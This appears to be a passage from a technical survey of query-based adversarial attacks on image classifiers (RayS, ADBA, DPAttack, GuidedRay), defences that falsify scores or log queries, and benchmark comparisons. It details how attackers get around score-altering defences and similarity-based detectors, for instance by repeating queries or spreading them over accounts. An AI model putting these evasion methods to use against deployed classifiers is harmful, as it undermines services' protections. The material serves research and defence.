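RayS, which Chen and Gu published in 2020, minimises the ℓ∞ distance without estimating a gradient. It considers only directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. These directions lead to the corners of the ℓ∞ limit, where Square Attack also searches. For such a direction, g is the radius, meaning the amount by which each pixel value must change before the label changes. The attacker starts with the direction that raises every value, then flips the sign of the change for some pixels and keeps the flips that reduce the radius.

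Suppose an image has three pixel values and its margin is −0.6. The margin rises by 3 for each unit added to the first value, falls by 1 for the second and rises by 2 for the third. The attacker knows none of these numbers. With the signs (+, +, +), the margin rises by 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 per unit, so a binary search finds the boundary at a radius of 0.6/4 = 0.15. The attacker then tries flipping one sign at a time:

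| Signs | Radius tested | Change in margin | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−, +, +) | 0.15 | −0.30 | original | Undo |
| (+, −, +) | 0.15 | +0.90 | wrong | Keep, new radius 0.10 |
| (+, −, −) | 0.10 | +0.20 | original | Undo |

One query at the old radius shows whether a sign flip helps. Only the successful flip needs a binary search, which finds the new radius, 0.6/6 = 0.10. The final signs match those of the weights (3, −1, 2), so no other pattern of signs gives a smaller radius.

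Flipping values one at a time would take far too long for photographs, so RayS flips them in blocks, starting with halves of the image, then quarters, then smaller blocks. SignHunter does the same using the classifier's scores.

With 1,000 queries, the attacker can get down to blocks of about 300 values in an ImageNet image, even if every flip takes only one query. Smaller details stay unchanged. RayS was designed only for untargeted attacks.

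### ADBA: comparing two directions without measuring either

RayS still needs a binary search after every successful flip to measure the new distance. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, point out that precise distances matter little early in the attack, when the misclassified images found in every direction are still far outside the allowed limit. Their attack flips two neighbouring blocks separately and looks for a radius at which only one of the two new directions gives a wrong label.

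Suppose the best radius so far is 0.40, and the boundary is at 0.27 in the first new direction and 0.23 in the second. The attacker tests both at the same radius each time:

- 0.40: both wrong, so try a smaller radius.
- 0.20: both original, so try a larger one.
- 0.30: both wrong, so try a smaller one.
- 0.25: only the second is wrong, so keep the second direction.

This takes eight queries, while locating both boundaries to within 0.001 would take 18. If neither direction gives a wrong label at 0.40, the attacker drops both after two queries.

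A variant called ADBA-md needs only four queries on average to compare two directions. It tests both at the median of the distances at which the boundary is likely to lie, rather than at the midpoint. Each direction then has an even chance of giving a wrong label, so if the two outcomes are independent, they differ half the time. The comparison therefore takes two attempts on average, with two queries each.

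The attack can choose a worse direction. It records 0.25 as the new radius, although the boundary is at 0.23, and it never finds the exact distance to the boundary in the old direction, which could have been 0.21. Wang and colleagues chose not to check because it would double the number of queries and improve the result very little.

### Why flipping signs works, and a better pattern to start from

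In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a theory for RayS and use it to design a faster attack, DPAttack. They compare the signs that RayS finds with the signs of the true gradient, which the fast gradient sign method uses.

RayS flips blocks of signs instead of guessing whole patterns, which would take too many tries. For a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker would need about 50 million random patterns for an even chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient. The limit in the paper's theorem is much looser, at about 15 trillion. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that RayS approaches the gradient's signs as long as it picks a block that is nearly the most influential at each level. Their guarantee weakens as the errors at different levels add up, and if they are large enough, it guarantees nothing. The theorem doesn't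 give the size of these errors in practice.

DPAttack starts from a better pattern than all plus signs and needs no queries to construct it. The attacker divides the photograph into small squares, typically 8 × 8 pixels, and breaks each square into waves of different frequencies. They measure how much the strength of each wave varies from square to square, then generate random noise with the same mix of frequencies. The signs of this noise are the starting direction.

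The reasoning is that classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary photographs. The evidence is mixed. On a vision transformer, the correlation between variation and sensitivity was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. On ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel the networks were most sensitive to.

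The pattern nevertheless worked well on ResNet-50, where its median starting radius was 0.069, compared with 0.341 for random noise and 0.533 for RayS. But a pattern of alternating blocks, which does not depend on the photograph's frequencies, had a median of 0.072. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving neighbouring pixels the same sign, as Square Attack does with its stripes.

The second improvement changes which signs are flipped together. Cutting the image into halves and quarters splits regions that share a sign in the starting pattern. If the correct signs within a block differ, flipping the block improves some values and worsens others, and the effects cancel. DPAttack instead treats each run of equal signs as a unit and flips groups of these runs. With squares of 8 × 8 pixels, this reduces the number of units from about 150,000 to 11,000. DPAttack compares pairs of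 flips much as ADBA does.

The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The version of DPAttack shown chooses the size of the squares separately for each image.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% |
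| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% |

DPAttack's lead is largest when few queries are allowed, and by 5,000 queries all three sign-flipping attacks succeeded on every image. Choosing the square size takes about 15 queries, so the version that does this can't succeed within ten. A version with a fixed square size succeeded on 37% of the images within ten queries.

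HopSkipJump performed much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' tests, where half the images were within 0.057 of the original after 1,000 queries. Its success rate hardly changed between 500 and 5,000 queries, which suggests that it wasn't working as intended. The results are therefore better evidence for DPAttack's advantage over RayS and ADBA than over HopSkipJump.

A further test on a vision transformer added the two improvements one at a time. With 500 queries and ADBA's method of dividing the image, the attack succeeded on 75.5% of images whether it started with the new pattern or with all plus signs. When it used the new pattern and also kept runs of equal signs together, the rate rose to 85.5%. With 500 queries, the new starting pattern therefore helped only in combination with the new way of grouping signs.

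### Finding a direction that reaches the target class

A targeted attack can't use RayS's starting direction, because brightening or darkening every pixel by the same amount rarely turns a photograph of a cat into one the classifier labels "dog". The attacker has no radius to reduce until they find a direction that reaches the target class.

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gets its starting direction by subtracting the original image from a photograph of the target class and keeping only the sign of each difference. Without the sizes of the differences, the direction doesn't lead to the photograph itself and may miss the target class entirely. On ImageNet, only 10.1% of such directions reached the target class at any distance. When the photograph came from some other class, 0.5% did.

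The attacker therefore has to test many directions using few queries. They add noise to the dog photograph, rotate it, crop it or change its colours, convert the result to signs and send one query. The query image is as far from the original, in ℓ2 distance, as the altered dog photograph is. If that distance is 80, each pixel value changes by 80/388, or about 0.21. If the classifier labels the query image "dog", the attacker keeps the direction and reduces the radius with RayS. Otherwise they discard the direction, even though it might have worked at another radius.

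Variety matters more than the quality of each direction, because if one direction fails, similar ones usually fail too. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions derived from photographs of the target class. Individual directions reached the target about as often in the most similar sets (38%) as in the most varied (40%), but 98% of the varied sets contained at least one working direction, compared with 73% of the similar sets.

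They then ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. Every attack except RayS received one photograph of the target class. Bounce is another attack that estimates the slope of the boundary.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
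| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

The ℓ∞ limit in the GuidedRay tests was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 but 0.2 for ImageNet. The ImageNet limit is four times the one in the DPAttack tests and lets each pixel value change by up to 51 on a scale of 0 to 255, so many of the successful ImageNet examples are probably visibly altered. Even with this limit, GuidedRay failed on most of the ImageNet images.

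With 5,000 queries on ImageNet, the attack's success rate rose from 40.2% when it was given one photograph of the target class to 57.9% with three and 77.4% with 30. These photographs are usually easy to find, so a real attacker would have little reason to use only one.

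## Defences that alter the scores or record the queries

The attacks in the previous sections depend on answers that the classifier's provider controls. Score-based attackers need to know whether a small change raised or lowered a score, so the provider can make the scores less precise or falsify them. Direct attacks, whether they use scores or labels, send long series of similar images, so the provider can store the queries and search for such series. Most of these defences, like defensive distillation, leave the decision boundary unchanged, and none requires the provider to train a new classifier.

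### Hiding a small difference in noise

The simplest defence adds random noise to every image before the classifier sees it. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) draws the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The same image gets slightly different scores each time. Ordinary users hardly notice, because the top label seldom changes, but the noise interferes with an attacker, who has to compare pairs of answers.

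Suppose a small shift in a NES attack raises the true dog score from 0.0500 to 0.0502. If the noise typically moves each answer by 0.0010, the typical error in the difference is √2 times as large, or 0.0014, which is seven times the difference the attacker wants to measure. The dog score appears to fall in about 44% of such comparisons, so the attacker does little better than guessing. Square Attack makes much larger changes. In the earlier example, one square raised the margin by 0.09, which is still easy to detect with an error of 0.0014.

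The effect of the noise therefore depends on its size relative to the attacker's shift. When NES used shifts as large as the noise (both 0.01), it almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But larger shifts make the gradient estimate less accurate, because real scores do not change linearly with the image. On ImageNet, raising the shift from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Qin and colleagues prove that the probability of misjudging a change is at most

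2 × L × ν × √d / (true difference)

where L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that an upper limit on the attacker's errors says little about a defence, which needs a lower one. The limit also exceeds 100% whenever ν is more than half the attacker's shift, which is where the defence should work best.

Qin and colleagues tested noise of 0.02 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image. They tuned each attack to the defence. The success rate fell from 100% to 75.5% for NES, from 98% to 46.4% for Bandits and from 97% to 68.6% for SignHunter, but only from 100% to 89.9% for Square Attack. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74.9% to 73.0%. After fine-tuning the network on noisy images, they could raise the noise to 0.05, but Square Attack still succeeded on 85.4% of images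 and accuracy fell to 71.2%.

### Making progress look like failure

A provider can also change the scores after classification without changing the top label. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defence, changes them so that they send attackers in the wrong direction. Fu and colleagues explain that it works on the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, measured in the network's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. This lead is the margin with its sign reversed.

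The simplest version divides the possible leads into intervals of length 6 and reverses the values within each one. If the true lead is between 0 and 6, the reported lead is 6 minus the true lead. An attacker who reduces the true lead from 5 to 4 sees the reported lead rise from 1 to 2 and undoes the change. If the true lead is between 6 and 12, the reported lead is 18 minus the true lead, so leads in a higher interval are still reported as larger than leads in a lower one.

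Attackers who know about this defence can get around it by keeping the changes that seem to set the attack back. A second version, AAA-sine, therefore uses a wavy curve, so that the reported lead rises with the true lead in some places and falls in others. Fu and colleagues got past this version too, with an attacker that keeps apparent improvements until 23 attempts in a row have failed, then keeps apparent setbacks until progress stops again, then switches back.

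Dashtbani and colleagues use the same idea in their Pendulum attack. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and protected by AAA-sine, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. The average number of queries in successful attacks rose from 115 to 2,946.

### Three proposals from 2026

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to stop attackers who switch direction. The provider again divides the leads into intervals of length 6, but also cuts each interval into 50 narrow strips. The reported lead follows a rising line in every second strip and a falling line in the others. For a true lead L between 0 and 6, the lines are

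rising: 1.8 + 0.7 × L
falling: 1.8 − 0.3 × L

The table shows what an attacker sees as the true lead shrinks.

| True lead | Reported by simple AAA | Reported by Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 3.06 | 3.86 |
| 2.82 | 3.18 | 0.95 |
| 2.70 | 3.30 | 3.69 |
| 2.58 | 3.42 | 1.03 |

An attacker who lowers the lead from 2.94 to 2.82 sees a large improvement and keeps the change. After that, every smaller lead above zero looks worse than 0.95. To escape, the attacker needs a single change that takes the true lead below zero, which would already be a successful attack. An attacker who instead looks for higher reported values gets stuck on the rising line in the same way.

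However, the two lines never overlap. Within this interval, a reported lead above 1.8 comes from the rising line and a lower one from the falling line, so an attacker who knew the constants could work out the true lead. Fu and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

Random Logit Scaling, from Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the network's raw outputs by the same random number m, which the provider draws anew for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, but the ratio between any two probabilities is raised to the power m. For the cat photograph from the first section, this gives:

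| m | Cat | Lynx | Fox | Dog | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.25 |
| 1 (true scores) | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.54 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.88 |

The slight alteration in the first section raised the margin from −0.54 to −0.51, far too little to notice among these swings. A low draw of m also misleads Square Attack on later queries. If it makes the attacker record a margin of −0.25, real improvements will look like failures unless m is low again.

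In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), the provider uses its full access to the network to compute the true gradient of the lead. It then looks for slightly different scores whose gradient points as far as possible from the true one. The top label must stay the same, and the total change to the scores is limited. On ImageNet, the provider adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores, to save time. The method uses no randomness, so the same image always gets the same answer.

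The resulting gradients are less misleading than the name suggests. The average angle between the true and the apparent gradient ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees across ten ImageNet photographs. An apparent gradient less than 90 degrees from the true one still points in a useful direction, and the proof that the defence slows gradient-estimating attacks relies on angles above 90. A second theorem, about random search, fits the measurements better. It implies that the attacker misjudges at least 28% of very small changes when the angle is 50 degrees.

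### How far the success rates fall

All three teams tested their defence against Square Attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The last row is for CIFAR-10 and the others are for ImageNet.

| Defence | Network | Query budget | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% |
| Dashed Line Defense | RegNet-Y | 2,500 | 96.9% | 23.6% |
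| Dashed Line Defense | MaxViT-T | 2,500 | 84.9% | 9.0% |
| Random Logit Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 100% | 59.6% |
| Random Logit Scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 100% | 48.5% |
| Gradient Confusion | ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Gradient Confusion | ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 99.4% | 30.7% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the networks and budgets differ. But Javeri and colleagues compared several defences under equal conditions. On ResNet-18, Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of images with Gradient Confusion, 43.4% with AAA and 47.3% with Random Logit Scaling. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, it succeeded less often with AAA (26.7%) than with Gradient Confusion (33.8%).

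Many of the attacks that still succeed do so very early. With m between 0.5 and 1,000, successful attacks on ResNet-50 took an average of 14 queries. Square Attack's random stripes and first few squares fool the network on many photographs, and false scores can't prevent that because the attacker has hardly used any scores yet.

Some other attacks were weakened more than Square Attack and some less, depending on how they use the scores. With the same wide range of m, SignHunter's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 100% to 21.4%, probably because it works through the image in a fixed order and can rarely correct a wrong decision. NES, which averages over many directions, still succeeded on 56.9% of images. Gradient Confusion lowered SignHunter's success rate on ResNet-18 from 99.0% to 14.5%, and Bandits' from 98.0% to 28.1%.

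Fu and colleagues also tried three tactics for getting around their defence. The most effective was simulated annealing, in which the attacker sometimes accepts a change that looks worse, but does so less often as the attack goes on. It succeeded on 39.1%, 33.7% and 18.6% of images for the three networks in the table, compared with 41.9%, 38.5% and 22.0% without the defence. The defence therefore hardly affects this tactic, but the tactic is much weaker than the ordinary attack, and a better one might succeed more often.

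In their theory, an ordinary attack on a randomised version of the defence succeeds at most 3% of the time, however many queries it makes, if the original lead is at least 6 and no single step changes that lead by more than 1. Attacks in the tests succeeded 9% to 28% of the time, which suggests that many photographs or steps don't meet these conditions.

### What honest users lose

None of the three defences changes the top label, so accuracy stays the same. But many users also need to know how much to trust an answer. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two.

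Dashtbani and colleagues measured this error for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| AAA-sine | 2.2% |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 3.0% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 4.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 4.0% |
| Random Logit Scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 4.5% |

AAA improves calibration because it also adjusts the confidence for that purpose. The last row is worse than it looks. When m can be as high as 1,000, 99% of draws are above 10, and the top class nearly always gets a score close to 100%. The calibration error is then the network's error rate, which is 4.5% here but would be about 25% on an ImageNet network that is right three times out of four. With such a wide range, returning the scores is no more useful than returning only the label.

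Dashed Line Defense can change the lead by up to 6. For example, a true lead of 5.9 lies on the falling line and becomes 0.03, which in a two-class problem lowers the confidence from 99.7% to 51%. Fu and colleagues report the limit of 6 but not the calibration error, and they recommend larger intervals only where exact scores matter less.

On average, Gradient Confusion changed the scores of 1,000 ImageNet photographs more than any of the four defences Javeri and colleagues compared it with. The absolute changes added up to 0.58 per photograph, so about 29 percentage points of probability moved between classes. The total for Random Logit Scaling was 0.33. Gradient Confusion also makes each classification take about 15% longer.

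### Asking the same question again

Attackers can reduce random errors by sending the same image several times and averaging the answers. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so 100 repetitions reduce it to a tenth. In the NES example, the attacker wanted to detect a difference of 0.0002 despite an error of 0.0014. Sending each of the two images 200 times takes 400 queries instead of two, but it reduces the error to 0.0001, and the attacker then gets the sign of the difference wrong only about 2% of the time.

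Whether sending the same image repeatedly helps depends on the attack. With a budget of 10,000 queries on ImageNet and input noise of 0.02, Qin and colleagues found that sending every image ten times reduced Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%. NES's failure rate rose from 76.2% to 78.1% because the repeats left fewer queries for further steps. With ten times the budget, NES still failed on 69.1% of images.

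Averaging helps an attacker less against Random Logit Scaling than against input noise, because if almost every answer is close to 100%, their average is too. Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 rounds, averaging ten answers in each. Averaging raised its success rate from 57% to 83% against input noise of 0.01, but only from 36% to 43% against the widest range of m.

Fu and colleagues considered choosing between their two lines at random for each query, but decided against it because an attacker could resend an image until both answers had appeared. They estimated that this would take five queries on average, but it would take only three if the two lines are equally likely. Repeating a query gives the attacker nothing new with fixed strips or with Gradient Confusion.

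### Ignoring the scores

Dashed Line Defense, Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion all leave the top label unchanged, so they have no effect on an attacker who uses only labels. Such an attacker can still use HopSkipJump or RayS, or train a substitute model as Papernot and colleagues did. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that label-only attacks need far more queries.

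That argument has become weaker. DPAttack, the label-only attack described in the previous section, succeeded on 92% of images within 500 queries against a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Square Attack succeeded on 49% to 60% within 10,000 queries against a ResNet-50 defended by Random Logit Scaling. The two tests used different photographs, but the gap is large enough that an attacker would probably do better by ignoring the falsified scores.

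Noise added to the image can also change the label near the decision boundary. A single wrong answer there can send HopSkipJump's binary search into the wrong half of the interval. Attackers can counter this too by repeating the query and taking the majority label. If the noise produces the wrong label 30% of the time, a majority vote over 15 answers is wrong 5% of the time.

In *PopSkipJump* (2021), Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause adapted HopSkipJump to classifiers that give noisy answers. Their attack makes more queries when the answers are noisier, so that the results stay as good as HopSkipJump's on a classifier without noise. As the noise decreases, the number of queries approaches HopSkipJump's. They tested several kinds of noise, including existing randomised defences, and found that these defences offered almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks.

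### Why attacks leave a trail

The second kind of defence relies on attackers sending many nearly identical images. In a NES attack on Inception-v3, each query image is about 0.5 units of ℓ2 distance from the current image, while unrelated photographs usually differ by tens of units or more. Late in a Square Attack, successive proposals differ in little more than two squares of 3 × 3 pixels. HopSkipJump sends 100 or more images very close to a single point on the boundary, because the slope can be estimated from labels only near the boundary.

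Most honest users send pictures that have little in common. A provider who stores earlier queries can therefore compare each new image with them and raise an alarm when too many are alike. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced this method, called stateful detection, in 2020. Their detector uses a neural network to turn each image into a short code and measures the distances between the codes from one account, according to Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*.

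### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight, a later detector, looks up exact matches, which is much faster than computing distances. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so small changes usually disappear. It then slides a fixed-length window along the image and computes a hash of the contents at each position. A hash is a short code that is always the same for identical data and almost always different for different data.

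Suppose a window covers four pixel values and the provider rounds down to multiples of 50:

| Image | Pixel values | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 62, 118, 131, 210 | 50, 100, 100, 200 |
| Slightly altered | 64, 116, 133, 207 | 50, 100, 100, 200 |
| Unrelated | 20, 35, 90, 160 | 0, 0, 50, 150 |

The first two windows have the same hash and the third has a different one. Blacklight keeps a random selection of each image's hashes as its fingerprint and compares them with a database of hashes from all earlier queries. It flags an image if enough of its hashes match, so an attack image can match an earlier one even when some of its windows have changed.

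### Adding the course of the scores

Similarity alone can't distinguish an attack from a security camera that photographs the same car park all day, so Lee and colleagues added a second test in June 2026. Once their detector has collected at least 15 similar queries, it tracks the score of the first query's labelled class across the whole series.

In an attack, each image builds on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. Cat scores of 0.70, 0.69, 0.69, 0.67, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.61 show such a trend, while 0.70, 0.66, 0.72, 0.69, 0.65, 0.71 and 0.68 only fluctuate. The detector applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical check of whether the values in a series are related to earlier ones. It raises an alarm if unrelated values would produce a pattern at least this strong less than 2.5% of the time. The provider can run the test even if customers receive only labels, because it has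 access to the scores internally.

Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary images and camera stills. They used five attacks: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and a variant of it, Square Attack, and SimBA. The table shows the averages. The false alarm rate here is the share of flagged queries that did not belong to an attack, although elsewhere the paper describes it as the share of benign queries that were flagged.

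| Detector | Attack queries found, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries found, ImageNet | False alarms, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, retuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity and scores | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The Blacklight figures come from the developers of a competing method, who deliberately included images that are difficult for Blacklight. Most of its false alarms came from the camera stills. Retuning removed them, but Blacklight then missed a third to almost half of the attack queries. If the false-alarm rate is a share of the flagged queries, it also depends on how common attacks are. In a real service, where almost all queries are honest, false alarms would make up a larger share of the queries the same detector flags.

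### Video stills, several accounts and storage

The second test relies on the scores of an honest image series having no trend. This isn't obvious for video, since the score for "car" may rise steadily as a car drives into view. Lee and colleagues shuffled the stills in the test above, which would have removed any such trend. A more convincing test used 100 series of 50 successive stills. The new detector raised no false alarms, whereas Blacklight flagged the series made up of very similar images. The remaining false alarms on ImageNet came partly from photographs with similar backgrounds.

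A detector that examines each account separately, like the one from 2020, can miss an attack spread over several accounts. Blacklight and the new method compare queries from all customers, so the number of accounts matters much less. But customers who independently send the same popular picture may look like a single attacker. It is also less clear whom to act against. Banning the account that sent the last image, one response Lee and colleagues mention, leaves the attacker's other accounts open.

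Qin and colleagues object that storing a long history and comparing every query with it takes a lot of memory and computation. Fingerprints reduce both considerably. For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues keep 75 windows per image and store them in a Bloom filter, a compact table that always reports a match for an item added before but occasionally reports one for an item that wasn't. At a false match rate of 1%, the filter needs about 10 bits per window, or roughly 90 bytes per image. A million queries would take about 90 megabytes, compared with 150 gigabytes for the uncompressed images. The detector also has to store the suspicious series themselves, so Lee and colleagues limit their number and length and discard those that have gone longest without a new image.

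Lee and colleagues also report that attacks adapted to similarity-based detectors, including Blacklight, have avoided detection.

Even an attack that the detector can recognise may finish before the detector flags it. The new method took an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, which is soon enough to interrupt almost any HopSkipJump attack, since those need hundreds or thousands of queries. But in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50, fewer than the 15 similar images the detector requires before it analyses the scores.

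## How the attacks compare on common benchmarks, hardened models and commercial services

Most published success rates and query counts come from the people who designed the attacks, and each team chose its own images, classifier and limits. Finding the strongest attack requires running many of them under the same conditions. Two large studies from 2023 did this, and their results depend heavily on what information they gave the attacker.

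### When two success rates measure different things

*Back in Black* separates three conditions that a paper may set for a successful attack: the classifier returns a wrong label, the attack stays within a query budget, and the altered image lies within a fixed distance of the original. Papers combine these conditions differently, so their success rates don't measure the same thing.

Its main example concerns two score-based attacks on Inception-v3. Square Attack has a success rate of 92.2%, and ZO-ADMM has one of 100% (98% in a table in the same survey). But Square Attack's rate includes only misclassified images within an ℓ2 distance of 5 from the original, while ZO-ADMM's includes those at any distance. Without a distance limit, even replacing the photograph with a different one would count as a success. The test conditions are also easy to misread. *Back in Black* lists Square Attack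 as having no query budget, although Andriushchenko and colleagues stopped it after 10,000 queries.

The attacker's goal matters at least as much. *Back in Black* gives figures for two attacks that rely on a substitute model, both against a ResNet-34 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. PRGF, by Cheng, Dong and colleagues, uses the substitute's gradient and needed an average of 328 queries for untargeted attacks and 5,498 for targeted ones. TREMBA needed 27 and 443. Both needed about 16 or 17 times as many queries to reach a particular label. The choice of starting images can also matter, as the GuidedRay tests showed.

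### How leaving out failures flatters an attack

Suppose two attacks try the same nine images with a budget of 10,000 queries. The first succeeds on five of them, after 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 queries, and fails on the other four. The second gets the same results on those five and also succeeds on the other four, after 900, 1,500, 4,000 and 8,000 queries.

Among successful attacks only, the median number of queries is 70 for the first attack and 90 for the second, which makes the second look worse even though it did at least as well on every image. The averages, 70 and 1,639, are even more misleading. Counting each failure as more than 10,000 queries makes both medians 90, but they still don't show the four failures, so a median is useful only alongside a success rate.

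An attacker who pays for queries can combine the two figures by including what they waste on failures:

queries per success = average for successes + (failure rate / success rate) × budget

In Andriushchenko and colleagues' ℓ2 test on Inception-v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries per successful attack and failed on 35.5% of images, while Square Attack averaged 1,100 and failed on 7.1%. If every failure uses the whole budget of 10,000 queries, SimBA needs about 6,200 queries for each adversarial example, more than three times Square Attack's total of about 1,900, despite its lower average.

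### BlackboxBench: 59 attacks in one program

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) rewrote 59 attacks from 2017 to 2023 as parts of a single program. Every query attack goes through four stages: it chooses a starting image, sends a query, generates a change and decides whether to keep it. Two attacks therefore differ only in the stages their designers changed.

The researchers count one evaluation each time they run one attack on one dataset against one classifier, with a given goal and distance measure. They made 14,950:

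| Type of attack | Attacks | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 16 | 988 |
| Label-only | 13 | 630 |
| Transfer from a substitute, without queries | 30 | 13,332 |

Only 11% of the evaluations are of query attacks. The rest are of transfer attacks, mainly because each transfer attack has to be tested on many pairs of substitute and target models.

For ImageNet, the query attacks used 1,000 photographs, one from each class. The perturbation limits were 0.03 for ℓ∞ and 3 for ℓ2, tighter than the 0.05 and 5 in many of the original papers. Untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries and targeted ones up to 100,000. The target was the class in the middle of the classifier's ranking, which is harder to reach than the runner-up but easier than the least likely class.

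The best score-based attack was MCG, short for Meta Conditional Generator. It prepares for each image before attacking it:

1. It adjusts a generator, a network that produces perturbations, to the image.
2. It adjusts a substitute model using the target's earlier answers, so that the substitute imitates the target more closely.
3. It combines the generator with an existing query attack, and uses the resulting images to improve the substitute further.

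The queries spent on one image can therefore help with the next, as they do when an attacker trains a substitute from scratch.

The Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack (CISA) was the best label-only method in all four combinations of goal and distance. It first builds an adversarial example on a substitute and then uses the target's labels to shrink the perturbation. The substitute's gradient guides the steps, as in the Biased Boundary Attack. CISA also uses earlier answers to adjust the length of its steps and the spread of its random changes.

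PRGF came close to MCG. Among the score-based attacks that don't use a substitute, Zheng and colleagues rank Square Attack as the best random search and SignHunter as the best gradient estimator. RayS led the label-only random searches. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on a ResNet-50, random searches generally needed fewer queries than label-only attacks that estimate a gradient. Suya and colleagues describe the same pattern for fixed ℓ∞ limits but find gradient estimation better for minimizing the perturbation's size.

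An attack can rank low because of how it was tested. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks with both distance measures, including some designed for only one. The distance limit also matters, because the attacks are easy to tell apart only at intermediate limits. When no pixel value could change by more than 1/255, the most successful attacks, MCG and Square Attack, each succeeded on only 31% of images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other score-based attack succeeded on all images.

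### Giving every attacker the same knowledge

MCG and CISA lead the benchmark partly because they use more information than Square Attack and RayS. An attacker with a good substitute model could also use it with the older attacks, and Suya and colleagues showed how much this can change a ranking.

Suya and colleagues examined ODS-RGF, an attack that uses the gradients of four substitute models to choose its random directions. Its designers had reported that it beat Square Attack, which used no substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could. They first built adversarial examples on the substitutes and sent these to the target, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which this failed.

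| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. Its average of 117 is consistent with about 95% of the examples transferring with a single query and the rest needing the usual 2,317. If so, nearly all the improvement comes from the transfer attack, and Square Attack only handles the remaining images.

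A substitute this good may be hard to obtain. Suya and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target's answers contain, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. They found no published attack for half of the 24 resulting combinations, including every one in which the attacker has plenty of data that matches the target's only partly or not at all. They consider this situation the most relevant in practice, because anyone can collect pictures from the web but few people can get a company's private training data.

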